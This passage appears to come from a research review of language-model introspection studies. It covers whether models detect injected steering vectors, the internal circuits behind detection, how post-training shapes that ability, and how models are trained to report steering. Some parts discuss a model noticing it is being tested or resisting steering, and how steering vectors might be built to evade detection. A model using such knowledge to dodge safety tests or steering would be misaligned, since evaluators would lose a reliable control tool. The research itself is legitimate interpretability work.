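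In a later version of the study, Hahami and colleagues used better tests, which a bias toward "yes" couldn't help the model pass. They showed the model ten sentences, injected a vector into one, and asked which one. They also injected vectors of different strengths into two sentences and asked which injection was stronger. The model did far better than chance on both tests, but only with injections in early layers. The researchers suggest that later injections leave too few layers for the model to turn the signal into an answer. They also conclude that a general shift toward "yes" fully explains the model's apparent success at yes-or-no detection.

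*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters had a similar ability to locate injections. The models had to choose one of ten positions or answer "none". They chose the right position in 44 to 66% of injected trials on average, and correctly answered "none" in 63 to 89% of clean trials. The researchers had kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so these figures don't describe typical concepts.

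### Where the studies disagree

The table compares what the three main studies found about each kind of information.

| Study | That something changed | Which concept | How strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lederman and Mahowald | Detected, partly by inference or agreement | Rarely named | Not tested |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Detected with some prompts | Partly identified from a list | Not tested |
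| Hahami and colleagues | No evidence beyond a bias toward "yes" | Rarely named or identified | Compared well in early layers, in the later version |

The main disagreement is about whether models can identify the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald's models had to name it, while Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model only had to choose it from a list of nine. A weak trace of a concept might be enough to pick it from a list but not to name it unaided, much as people may recognise a name they can't recall. A model could therefore have both content-agnostic detection and a separate trace of the concept. Hahami and colleagues' model did little better than chance when choosing from a list, but it was smaller and they scored its written answer rather than its middle layers.

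The studies also differ on whether detection and identification depend on the same ability. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model, prompts that improved one tended to improve the other, with a correlation of 0.68, but the most informative prompt for identification left detection at chance. They found no significant correlation in the two larger models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also found evidence of separate mechanisms for detection and identification in other open-weight models.

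## Can models tell an injected vector from a misleading prompt?

Lindsey's test and its replications in open models mostly compare trials with an injection to trials without one. In May 2026, Singh and colleagues objected that this comparison can't show what a model has detected when it answers "yes". On every injected trial, someone has changed the model's activations and the model's state is unusual, while neither is true on any clean trial. A model that detects only that something is odd therefore gets the same score as one that detects the interference.

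Lederman and Mahowald asked whether a model that notices an injection also knows which concept was injected. Singh and colleagues ask how the model notices the injection. They suspect it uses generic anomaly detection, perhaps the same ability it uses to judge whether a text looks normal.

### A strange prompt with no injection

To separate the two explanations, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the model's state may be unusual even though nobody has changed its activations directly. In these trials, which they call the gaslight condition, the prompt pushes the model toward a concept with statements such as "You can't stop thinking about sushi" or "Sushi is life". They used 32 concepts, from "apple" to "vagueness".

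| Trial | Activations changed by the experimenter | Something unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | No | No |
| Injected vector | Yes | Yes |
| Misleading prompt | No | Yes |

Singh and colleagues ran the test in two forms. In the two-way form, the model could answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether the experimenter had injected a thought. A model that detects interference with its activations should answer "no" to a misleading prompt, while one that detects only that something is unusual should answer "yes". In the three-way form, they told the model that they would inject a thought on a third of the trials, manipulate the prompt on another third and do nothing on the rest, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

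The model had to begin its answer with the number of an option, so it chose an option before it could write anything about the concept. This also allowed Singh and colleagues to steer only the tokens of the final question, "Trial 1: What do you detect?", and not the answer. For Gemma, steering the prompt alone had no effect, so they steered the answer as well.

| Model | Two-way test | Three-way test |
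|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Detects many injections with few false alarms, but also reports injections after misleading prompts | Near chance, with too many "injection" answers |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Detects some injections with few false alarms, less clearly than the 70B model | Guesses on both injected and misleading-prompt trials |
| Gemma 3 27B | Detects some injections with few false alarms, under one of two wordings | Mostly answers that nothing happened |
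| Qwen2.5 72B | Almost never reports an injection | Rarely reports anything (7.7% at most) and doesn't distinguish the causes |

Qwen2.5 72B did not reproduce Lindsey's effect under either wording of the two-way prompt, so its failure on the three-way test is weak evidence for or against the objection. The Llama models reproduced the effect under both wordings. No model that passed the two-way test reliably told the two causes apart in the three-way test. Singh and colleagues searched over layers and strengths and reported the settings at which each model was most often correct, so badly chosen settings are unlikely to explain the failures.

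They remark that if detection in the two-way test were evidence of introspection, Llama 3.1 70B would be much more introspective than Claude. The comparison is a little unfair to Claude, because Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model also named the concept.

The 70B Llama model did better than guessing. Under a conversational wording of the three-way prompt, it answered "injection" on 40.2% of injected trials and on 17.3% of trials with a misleading prompt. This gap could reflect some ability to identify the cause, but it could also arise without any. Suppose a model detects something odd on 80% of injected trials and 35% of misleading-prompt trials, then picks one of the two causes at random. It would answer "injection" on 40% of injected trials and 17.5% of misleading-prompt trials. Consistent with this, Llama attributed injected trials to the prompt about as often as it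 reported an injection.

If a model confuses injections with misleading prompts, that would partly reassure a safety tester who steers it, because strange prompts also occur in ordinary use. At Llama's rates, an impression of having been injected is 2.3 times as likely after an injection as after a misleading prompt. If the model met 100 misleading prompts for every injection, about 98% of these impressions would come from prompts, so they would be poor evidence that it was in a laboratory.

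### How much the failures prove

A model could pass the three-way test without introspecting, because the misleading statements are in its prompt. It could answer "prompt" whenever it finds a sentence about being obsessed with sushi, and "injection" when something seems odd but there is no such sentence. The models failed to do even this, which may mean that they didn't understand the task or didn't connect the statement to the option that described it. It would be informative to ask an unsteered model whether its prompt contains an instruction to dwell on a concept. A model that couldn't answer this would fail the three-way test however well it could detect changes in its activations.

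The two-way test is ambiguously worded. It describes injected thoughts as "patterns in your neural activity", but telling a model that it can't stop thinking about sushi also puts a thought into its mind, in an everyday sense. If the model has only two options, "yes" is therefore an understandable answer.

The injection layer matters too. Singh and colleagues' best settings were at layers 2 to 8, and for Llama 3.1 70B it was layer 2 of 80, whereas Lindsey's main test worked best about two thirds of the way through Claude. Singh and colleagues also took each vector from the activations at the concept's own word, while Lindsey took his from the last token before the answer. Adding the vector for "sushi" near the start of the network is about as close as steering gets to writing "sushi" in the text. Nearly all the layers then process it much as they would a word, so it is understandable if a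 model mistakenly attributes the injection to the prompt. An injection late in the network, which no text could closely imitate, might be easier to distinguish from a prompt if the model detected it at all.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that there will probably always be some prompt that produces activations similar to those after an injection, in which case no model could distinguish prompts from injections in general.

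They also could not test Claude, which may differ from the open models. The forum post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no effect in that model and suggests that the Assistant character Anthropic creates in post-training may make introspection possible in a way that Llama's does not. The post goes too far in treating this null result as a refutation of the idea that all large post-trained models can introspect, since Lederman and Mahowald did obtain reports of injections from the same Llama model with a different procedure. But the suggestion about post-training is plausible, and only Anthropic can run the three-way test that would check it on Claude.

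### Why passing would not be enough either

Singh and colleagues set two requirements for introspection in a strong sense, meaning a dedicated ability to inspect one's own internal states. The first, privileged access, comes from Song and colleagues and requires the report to depend on something about the model's state that nobody could work out from the input. Concept injection meets this requirement by design. The text is the same on injected and clean trials, and the experimenter alone decides which trials are injected, so an observer who sees only the text can only guess, and a model that does better than chance must be using its activations.

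The second requirement of Singh and colleagues is second-order computation, which means that the model's report must come from a second-order representation. A first-order representation is about the task, for example that the text is about sushi, while a second-order representation is about another representation, for example that the model's thought about sushi is out of place. This requirement is close to Lindsey's criterion of metacognitive representation.

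Privileged access can't establish that a language model introspects, because everything the model does depends on its activations. When a model classifies a film review as negative, its answer comes from its internal state, yet nobody says that it has introspected on its representation of sentiment. Singh and colleagues compare this difference to the one between an ordinary computer program, which uses the values in its memory, and a reflective program, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on those descriptions.

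Their main example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length (norm) of an activation vector exceeds a threshold. Suppose the vectors at some layer normally have a length of about 10 and never exceed 12, and the threshold is 15. If an experimenter adds a vector of length 12 at right angles to the existing one, the new length is √(10² + 12²), or about 15.6, and the rule prints its message. The rule would catch every such injection with no false alarms, compared with a 20% detection rate for Claude Opus 4.1. Its message would be true and would depend on the state it describes, without that dependence passing through any text. But the rule only reacts to a length, as a thermostat reacts to heat, and has no representation of its activations as activations.

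The rule, taken literally, doesn't describe Claude, because Lindsey's random vectors rarely caused a report even when they were longer than concept vectors that did. But the objection remains, because a rule that triggers a report when the activations lie unusually far along any of a few hundred directions would also ignore most random vectors, without monitoring anything.

The same reasoning limits Singh and colleagues' own experiment. They grant that identifying the source of a disturbance is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-monitoring, although an appendix to one version of the paper calls it "a minimal requirement". It isn't necessary because a system can register its own state without knowing the cause, just as a person can notice a headache without knowing what brought it on. It isn't sufficient because injected vectors and misleading prompts may leave different numerical traces,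 which two threshold rules could tell apart without self-monitoring. The three-way results therefore show that reports of an injection are poor evidence of introspection, which is enough for the objection, but they don't show that the models lack introspection.

The first requirement rules out another popular test. Ji-An and colleagues gave a Llama model sentences labelled according to its own activations, and treated its success at predicting further labels as a sign of introspection. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers predicted such labels as well as the model did or better, given only the starting vectors of the words, before any layer had processed them. When they chose a direction whose labels no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. Singh and colleagues raise the same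 objection to a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models predict how strongly they hold competing beliefs, such as that the capital of France is Paris or Rome. The models were right 42 to 54% of the time, while a classifier that saw only the vectors for "France" and "Rome" was right 50 to 57% of the time. These results show that the tests can be solved without privileged access, though a model might also fail on an arbitrary direction because such a direction is hard to learn from a few examples.

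### Replies and rival explanations

Zou and colleagues replied to the objection in a September 2026 study of where models locate an injection. They argue that anomaly detection and introspection are compatible, because detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of a process that meets Lindsey's criteria.

Part of the dispute is thus about the word "introspection". Singh and colleagues accept that the researchers they criticise define it by what a model can do, but object to the richer meaning that a phrase like "introspective awareness" suggests. The remaining question is whether the models respond to anything unusual or to something more specific. Zou and colleagues ran two controls that bear on this. In one, they injected random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors. In the other, they injected nothing and replaced one of the ten words in the prompt with the name of the concept.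 The table gives percentages for the version of the task with positions numbered in order.

| | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right position, concept vector | 48.3 | 71.6 | 84.2 |
| Right position, random vector | 0.8 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Right position, concept word in the text | 1.0 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| Any position reported, random vector | 3.4 | 24.9 | 4.6 |
| Any position reported, nothing changed | 3.3 | 30.0 | 6.7 |

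Random vectors caused no more reports than clean trials did. Zou and colleagues infer that the models respond to what the experimenter injected, not merely to the presence of an anomaly.

The control does rule out an alarm that responds to size alone. It is weaker evidence against Singh and colleagues' broader idea, for two reasons. Zou and colleagues had screened their concepts but not the random vectors, so the comparison is between the best concepts and typical random directions. And later layers largely ignore random directions, as Turner and colleagues found with GPT-2-XL. A random vector may therefore produce nothing that the rest of the network would treat as unusual. (The clean rates are also rough, since they come from only 30 prompts per model.)

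The control with the replaced word is closer to Singh and colleagues' experiment, because it changes the text without directly editing the activations. The models rarely reported it as an injection. But one new word hardly stands out in a list of ten assorted words. Replacing one of the ten words with "You can't stop thinking about bread" would better match the misleading prompts. Zou and colleagues injected at layer 0 or layer 3, so their results, like those of Singh and colleagues, concern disturbances near the bottom of the network.

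Pearson-Vogel and colleagues argue that their model's partial success at picking the injected concept from a list rules out explanations based on generic noise. But naming the concept correctly provides no evidence of whether it came from an injected vector or a prompt, because a model given a misleading prompt about sushi can also say that the concept is sushi.

Another critic doubts that the models detect even an anomaly. The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* covers 14 open models and attributes the shifts in their yes-or-no answers to how confident they were before the injection. If steering only makes a model less confident, a model that would have answered "no" may sometimes answer "yes" without detecting an injection or any unusual state. This explanation fits yes-or-no questions better than the task of Zou and colleagues, where lower confidence alone would not help a model pick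 the right one of ten positions.

### What kind of evidence would help

Singh and colleagues doubt that any test of answers alone could establish second-order computation. They draw on research into human metacognition, which shows that two people can be equally accurate at a task but differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Disrupting certain areas at the front of the brain can also impair people's confidence judgements without impairing their performance. These findings suggest that judging how well one did a task is a separate process from doing it.

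A comparable result for a language model would be an intervention that stops the model from reporting changes to its state but doesn't otherwise affect how it handles the injected concept. Singh and colleagues would also look for an internal signal that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing and that the model uses for something besides answering the experimenter, for example to hedge when its processing has gone wrong. They cite *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which traces detection to particular components of a model, as a first step toward such evidence.

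## How a model detects an injected vector

Lindsey did not establish how Claude detects an injected vector, and he cites this as a reason not to equate the ability with human introspection. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, with Lindsey as an adviser, looked for the mechanism in open-weight models. They found that certain internal features make the model answer "no" by default when asked whether it detects an injection, and that an injection can suppress these features.

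Most of their experiments used Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers and did best at the task among open models of similar size. They used Lindsey's prompt and his method for making vectors, with his 50 concepts and 450 more. They usually injected the vectors at layer 37 with a strength of 4. They used GPT-4.1-mini to judge the answers.

### Four measures

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Injected trials in which the model reports an injected thought |
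| False positive rate | Clean trials in which the model reports an injected thought |
| Introspection rate | Injected trials in which the model reports a thought and names the concept |
| Forced identification rate | Injected trials in which the model names the concept after the researchers have written "yes" for it |

To test forced identification, the researchers begin the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let the model finish. This tests whether the model can name the concept, regardless of whether it would have reported an injection on its own. Macar and colleagues concentrate on detection because steering alone can make the model more likely to produce the right word.

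Gemma detected 38.2% of injections on average, but the rate varied widely between concepts. It detected 55 of the 500 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others. It detected "garlic" in every trial but missed "silk", "mirrors" and "irony" every time. With "irony" injected, the model remarked that it felt like "a character in a philosophical joke" after denying that it had detected anything.

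The prompt numbers each trial, and the false positive rate of 0% holds only for the numbers 1 to 10. "Trial 30" reliably made the model claim to detect apples. Three of seven prompt versions gave no false positives, including one that called for caution and understated how often injections happen. When the prompt didn't explain the experiment, false positives rose and detection fell. Asking the model to write a story about an AI reporting its state also produced false reports.

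### Is it just a push toward "yes"?

The simplest rival explanation is that some concept vectors happen to point partly along a direction that makes the model say "yes". The model would then report an injection for "garlic" but not for "silk" because the "garlic" vector has a much larger component along this direction.

To test this, Macar and colleagues split the concepts into 242 that the model detected at least 32% of the time and 258 that it detected less often. They took the difference between the two groups' average vectors as the candidate direction. They then divided each concept vector into its projection onto this direction and the remainder, and swapped one part at a time with the same part of a randomly chosen concept's vector from the other group.

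Suppose the candidate direction is the first coordinate, the vector for "garlic" is (5, 2) and the vector for "silk" is (1, −3). Replacing the projection of "garlic" with that of "silk" gives (1, 2), and replacing only the remainder gives (5, −3). If only the first coordinate affects detection, the model should miss (1, 2) as often as "silk" and detect (5, −3) as often as "garlic".

| Concepts | Original vectors | Projection swapped | Remainder swapped |
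|---|---|---|---|
| Often detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Rarely detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Both swaps moved the detection rate about halfway toward the other group's, so the remainder matters nearly as much as the projection. But the test can mislead if the candidate direction is only roughly right, because part of the true "yes" direction then ends up in the remainder, and swapping the remainder will have an effect even if a single direction fully explains detection. Macar and colleagues repeated the test with the direction that best predicted detection rates. The remainder then mattered even more, but this direction explained only 44% of the variation between concepts, so it may be a poor estimate too.

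In their other test, which doesn't require estimating a direction, they took two concepts, A and B, and injected both A − B and B − A. These vectors point in opposite directions, so under the rival explanation, if one pushes the model toward "yes", the other pushes it away by the same amount. At most one vector of each pair should then trigger a report. This prediction holds even if the explanation involves several directions, because several linear pushes combine into a push along one direction.

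Both vectors triggered detection in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of often-detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of 1,000 pairs of rarely detected concepts. A linear push toward "yes" can't produce this result. The result also fits Lindsey's finding that reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals.

A non-linear explanation is still possible, in which injections in either direction lower the model's confidence in its "no" answer. The size of the disturbance can't be the whole cause, because a concept vector's length hardly predicts whether the model detects it. But some directions may disrupt the model's processing more than others.

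The rival explanation is also partly right, since swapping the projection changed detection a great deal. The candidate direction seems to represent something like factual confidence. It favours the tokens "facts" and "knowledge" over "confused" and "ambiguous", and steering ordinary conversations along it made the model more assertive and less cautious. "Garlic" may be detected more often than "irony" partly because its vector makes the model more likely to commit to a claim.

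### From the disturbance to the answer

Macar and colleagues next used two interventions to find the parts of the network that produce the answer. One resets a component to its normal value during an injected trial, to test whether the model needs the change in that component to detect the injection. The other copies the component's value from an injected trial into a clean one, to test whether that change is enough to produce a false report.

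Resetting the feed-forward part of layer 45, eight layers after the injection, cut detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. It was also the only component that clearly raised detection when copied into clean trials. Resetting the attention part of any one layer had little effect.

To look inside the feed-forward parts, Macar and colleagues used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate a feed-forward part's calculation instead of rebuilding activations. They describe a circuit that works in three steps:

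1. The injected vector activates many "evidence carriers". These features are most common in layer 38, just after the injection, and each responds more strongly as the injection moves the state further in its own preferred direction.
2. The evidence carriers suppress "gate" features in layers 45 to 61. The gates are most active when there is no injection, and they promote the answer "No".
3. If the gates become weak enough, "No" loses its advantage and the model can report an injection.

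The intermediate step explains how opposite vectors can both trigger a report. A single feature takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can respond to a vector or to its opposite, but not to both. Two carriers can cover both directions if each responds to one. In the following invented example, a gate has a resting value of 10, each carrier subtracts its activity from that value, and the model outputs "no" while the gate is above 5.

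| Injection along one line | Carrier for positive pushes | Carrier for negative pushes | Gate | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0 | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| −2 | 0 | 2 | 8 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | No |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 | No |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 | Yes |

The strongest gate in Gemma follows this pattern, and its activation falls as the injection gets stronger in either direction. In ordinary text, it responds to words that come before an emphatic "no", such as "can't say" in "can't say no". Some carriers are specific to a subject, such as one that responds to geological terms and is active for "granite". Others respond to interjections and informal transitions, whatever the concept.

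Macar and colleagues selected the 200 features that most promoted the answer "No" and reset them, starting with the strongest. This reduced the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied these features' values from injected trials into clean ones, the model reported an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. The 200 features that most promoted "Yes" had almost no effect in either test. The model therefore seems to report an injection because features that promote "No" are suppressed, rather than because features that promote "Yes" are activated.

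The evidence carriers' contribution to detection is much harder to isolate. Resetting about 441,000 of them cut detection from 38.6% to 13.8%, but copying all of them into clean trials raised it only to about 10.5%. Their effect on the gates is clearer. In the six concepts tested, resetting the carriers at least roughly doubled the activity of the strongest gate. This happened both for "trees", which the model detected 97% of the time, and for "monuments", which it never detected. Injecting a rarely detected concept still suppresses the gate, but usually not enough for the model to detect the concept.

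These results are good evidence for the gates, with two reservations. Transcoders only approximate the model, so their features may not match its computation exactly, an objection Zou and colleagues raise in their study of where models locate injections. The gates also appear to be general features for saying "no", and Macar and colleagues did not check whether injections suppress them when the question is about something else. If injections do, the same circuit could produce the general shift toward "yes" that other researchers found in smaller models.

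### Naming the concept

Gemma detected injections best in the middle layers, but forced identification kept improving as the injection moved toward the late layers. Resetting the gates removed about three quarters of detections but lowered forced identification only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so the model could still name many concepts after it had mostly stopped reporting injections. Resetting the evidence carriers lowered identification further, to 38.3%, probably because some carriers represent the concept itself. Detection and identification therefore share some early components but mostly depend on different later ones. This gives a mechanism for what Lederman and Mahowald observed in model outputs, where models detected an injection but guessed "apple" as the concept.

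Zou and colleagues found a similar division in the three smaller models they asked to locate injections. In each model, a group of 32 attention heads in the middle layers largely controls whether the model reports any position. One or two heads in a later layer, which they call router heads, help determine which position it reports.

They tested this by combining activity from two trials. They took the middle-layer heads' outputs from a trial with an injection at one position, and the router heads' outputs from a trial with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38 to 40% of cases and the middle-layer heads' position in only 3 to 5%. When the middle-layer heads had their normal outputs, the models mostly answered "none", even when the router heads' outputs carried information about a position.

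Attention heads are important in the location task because the disturbance is at one earlier token, and attention has to carry the information to the end of the prompt. Macar and colleagues found that no single head mattered much in Gemma, but they studied a different task, so the results don't necessarily conflict. The two circuits may have little in common except that both separate whether to report something from what to report.

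### Where the ability comes from

The base version of Gemma reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and in about 40% of trials with one, so its answers didn't indicate whether a vector had been injected. Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B to find out which stage of post-training changes this, since it is an open model whose developers publish a copy from each stage.

After pre-training, OLMo went through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate good example answers. The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learned from pairs of answers, one better than the other. DPO reduces this loss:

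loss = −log σ(β[g(better) − g(worse)])

Here g is how much training has raised the log-probability of an answer since this stage began, σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls only if g for the better answer rises relative to g for the worse one. Raising both log-probabilities by the same amount does not change the loss, whereas supervised fine-tuning only makes the example answers more likely.

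After supervised fine-tuning, the official model often reported injections in clean trials, more often than it did in injected ones. After DPO, its false positive rate fell to about zero, while it still detected roughly one injection in ten. Macar and colleagues then ran their own short versions of the training on 5,000 pairs of answers to find what caused the change.

| Training | Detection rate minus false positive rate (percentage points) |
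|---|---|
| Official supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Official DPO | +9.8 |
| Short DPO run | +14.4 |
| Short run with a different contrastive loss | +14.3 |
| DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 |
| Imitating only the better answers | −13.5 |
| DPO with better and worse assigned at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with better and worse reversed | −21.8 |

Every row starts from the official fine-tuned model, except the two official rows and the base-model row. Training on the same good answers helped when the model compared them with worse ones, but not when it only imitated them. The subject of the training pairs mattered much less. DPO on mathematics alone gave a difference of 7.8 points, and DPO without the safety data still gave 11.5. The model therefore didn't need training on questions about its own thoughts.

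Macar and colleagues don't know why contrastive training helps. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) suggests a possible reason from a different task, in which Llama 3.3 70B learned to describe behaviours it had acquired in earlier fine-tuning. Adding DPO after supervised fine-tuning made the descriptions much more accurate, perhaps because the model learned to prefer true reports to plausible false ones. OLMo's results fit this explanation, since the most obvious change after DPO was that false positives disappeared.

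However, DPO can't be the whole explanation for Gemma. The best short DPO run on Gemma's base model reached a difference of only 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's finished model. The results also depended on β. In OLMo, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 removed the benefit.

Lindsey's tests left open whether post-training creates the ability or only reveals it. Post-training seems to create at least part of the mechanism, because the characteristic fall in the gates' activity on both sides of zero is much weaker in Gemma's base model. The evidence carriers may exist before post-training. A reader commenting on the online summary of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* proposes that preference training builds a route from representations the model already has to its answer. The reader compares this to refusal, where base models already represent sensitive content but learn to refuse only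 in post-training.

### Detection that the model does not report

Post-training also teaches models to deny having thoughts or inner states. Macar and colleagues suspected that this training hides some detections, so they weakened Gemma's learned tendency to refuse. At strength 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the false positive rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. Detection also improved in four other models, though only slightly in OLMo. Weakening a random direction by the same amount had little effect. The gates kept their usual pattern, so they are not simply part of the refusal mechanism.

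The change may have made Gemma more likely to report a signal without making the signal any clearer. Suppose that an injection adds a fixed amount to a signal with normally distributed noise, and that the model says "yes" when the signal passes a threshold. If the original false positive rate was really 0.1%, lowering the threshold until that rate reached 7.3% would by itself raise detection from 10.8% to about 65%. The observed detection rate was almost exactly that, which supports the view that the information was already present before the change.

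Macar and colleagues also trained a single bias vector, which works like a steering vector that is always on. They trained it on 400 concepts and tested it on the other 100. Detection rose by 74.7 percentage points and the introspection rate by 54.7, with no false positives. The bias vector is the same in injected and clean trials, so the model must distinguish them through its own processing of the injected vector. Fonseca Rivera found that fine-tuning can also teach smaller models to detect steering, and Macar and colleagues consider the mechanism in those models consistent with the circuit they describe.

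Gemma's denials are therefore poor evidence that it has detected nothing. But the hidden ability that the bias vector brings out is narrow. With the vector, Gemma recognised answers that someone else had written for it only 16.1% of the time, down from 36.3%. It was also less likely to mention hints that had changed its answers. The rate fell from 37.5% to 21.5% on one set of test questions and from 44.6% to 19.4% on another. Its answers on these tests were about half as long. The vector seems to make Gemma more assertive about itself, which helps it report injections but also makes it less likely to doubt that it wrote something.

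### Self-monitoring or a specialised anomaly detector?

Macar and colleagues call the circuit an anomaly detector. They argue that it does something more interesting than turn a concept into a word, because the model has to assess whether its state fits the rest of the context. Some evidence supports this reading, since the circuit responds to many unrelated concepts and to opposite directions, and the report depends on the change itself. A steering experiment also hints that later layers represent the anomaly. Steering ordinary conversations along the difference between often-detected and rarely detected concepts, measured at layer 37, made the model's answers more assertive but no more surprised. When the difference was measured at layer 45, after the model had processed the injection, the answers also expressed more surprise. This could be a sign of a metacognitive representation, although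 text that sounds surprised doesn't have to come from one.

On the more sceptical reading, every known part of the circuit has an ordinary function. Features for geology respond to "granite", features for interjections respond to something out of place, and together they suppress features for saying "no". None of these has to represent the model's own state, so the circuit falls short of the second-order computation that Singh and colleagues require. They add that a feature that represents an intervention should respond to the intervention itself and not merely to a cue that usually accompanies it. Macar and colleagues' experiments can't distinguish between these two kinds of response, because they varied the injected vector but never produced a similar disturbance by other means. The side effects of the bias vector are also evidence against a general self-monitor. If the vector had strengthened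 one, the model should have become better at recognising text it hadn't written, but it didn't.

A self-monitor should also be able to read states that arise naturally. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, tested this with a much simpler kind of report. They fine-tuned small models, mainly Llama 3.2 1B, to report a single internal value, such as the activity of one neuron. They then compared reports of the neuron's natural activity with reports of values they had injected.

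| Natural values | Inserted values | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Inaccurate | The model guesses the value from the text |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | The model detects anomalies but can't read its normal state |
| Accurate | Accurate | The model reads the value itself |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the models mostly guessed neurons' values from the text. They predicted natural values well but often failed to notice when someone had replaced them. Training on replaced values as well made the reports accurate in both cases, at least for the neurons included in training.

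In these models, many of the attention heads that carried natural values also carried inserted ones. Tang and colleagues conclude that the components for detecting anomalies also report natural signals. But the overlap was only partial, and their training rewarded both kinds of report, which would encourage the model to use the same components for both. They also accept that reporting a neuron's value is a direct translation of a state and doesn't require a metacognitive representation. Their results show that a model can learn to use one mechanism to detect anomalies and report natural signals, but Gemma's circuit had no such training, and Macar and colleagues tested it only on injected vectors.

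## Whether noticing steering helps a model resist it

A model that detects an injected vector might be able to counteract its effect, for example by giving the answer it would have given without steering. That would make steering less useful for control and less reliable in safety tests. There is little sign so far that models do this. Training models to report steering made them easier to steer. A large model without such training sometimes stops mid-response under steering and returns to its task, but possibly only because it can read what it has already written.

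### Training models to report injections

Fonseca Rivera and David Africa fine-tuned seven open-weight chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They made their vectors much as Lindsey did, using 152 everyday words for comparison. They added each vector about two thirds of the way through the network, at the last token of the prompt but not at the answer's tokens.

They trained LoRA adapters on 500 concepts, using 6,828 injection examples and as many ordinary instructions, included to preserve the models' general abilities. In half of the injection examples, a concept vector was injected and the model had to name the concept. In another quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. One eighth used a random vector of the same length, and the last eighth used no vector. In both cases, the correct answer was that there was no injected thought, so the models learned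 to deny injections of random vectors.

The researchers then tested the models on 121 new concepts, including abstract nouns, computer code and words in 13 languages.

| Model | Detected before training (%) | Detected after training (%) | Named after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9 | 95.5 | 71.2 |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8 | 94.8 | 70.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 90.8 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7 | 86.9 | 68.5 |
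| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6 | 85.5 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0 | 50.0 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1 | 43.3 | 29.1 |

The trained models named most of the concepts they detected, unlike the untrained models that guessed "apple" in Lederman and Mahowald's experiments. None of the trained models reported an injection in the standard clean trials. But in side tests on Gemma, the false positive rate was 4 to 6% when the researchers varied the token position. A version trained only with injections a quarter of the way through the network reported an injection in every clean trial.

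Fonseca Rivera and Africa don't know why the DeepSeek model and the smaller Llama did so much worse. The Llama figure may be unreliable, since the same model had a detection rate of 88% in another of their tests at the same depth.

Misleading text made detection harder. When the prompt was about one concept and the researchers injected another, Gemma named the injected concept 70% of the time. The researchers did not test a misleading prompt without an injection, which Singh and colleagues used to distinguish interference from mere strangeness.

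### A detector for certain directions

To find out what the training had taught, Fonseca Rivera and Africa made vectors for the same kinds of concepts with other methods, scaled them to the same length, and measured their cosine similarity to vectors made with the method used in training.

| How they made the vector | Cosine similarity | Detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | 1.00 | 89 |
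| Difference of geometric medians | 0.94 | 96 |
| K-means | 0.91 | 96 |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91 |
| Support vector machine | 0.80 | 89 |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.29 | 1 |
| Independent component analysis | 0.29 | 3 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9 |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0 |

The model reported steering when the vector pointed in nearly the same direction as a training vector, and almost never otherwise. The researchers conclude that it learned to detect certain directions rather than anomalies in general.

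The table supports this, but the training made that result likely because it rewarded the models for answering "no" to random vectors. The researchers also tested nothing between 0.29 and 0.70, so the point at which detection fails is unknown. They suggest that someone could avoid detection with a method such as principal component analysis. This would help only if the resulting vectors still steered the model toward the concept, and the researchers did not check whether they did.

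They had expected detection to depend on direction because of a standard result in statistics. If activations vary from prompt to prompt in a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, the signal-to-noise ratio determines how well the best possible detector can do:

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Here v is the steering vector, α is the injection strength, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the activations normally vary in each direction. The ratio is how far the injection moves the state relative to the normal variation in that direction.

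Suppose a model's activations normally vary with a standard deviation of 2 in the first coordinate and 0.5 in the second, independently of each other. At strength 1, the vector (2, 0) moves the state by one standard deviation and (0, 2) moves it by four, although both have the same length. A detector with false alarms in 1% of clean trials would detect the first vector 9% of the time and the second 95% of the time. Doubling the first vector's strength would raise its detection rate to 37%, and doubling the strength again would raise the rate to 95%.

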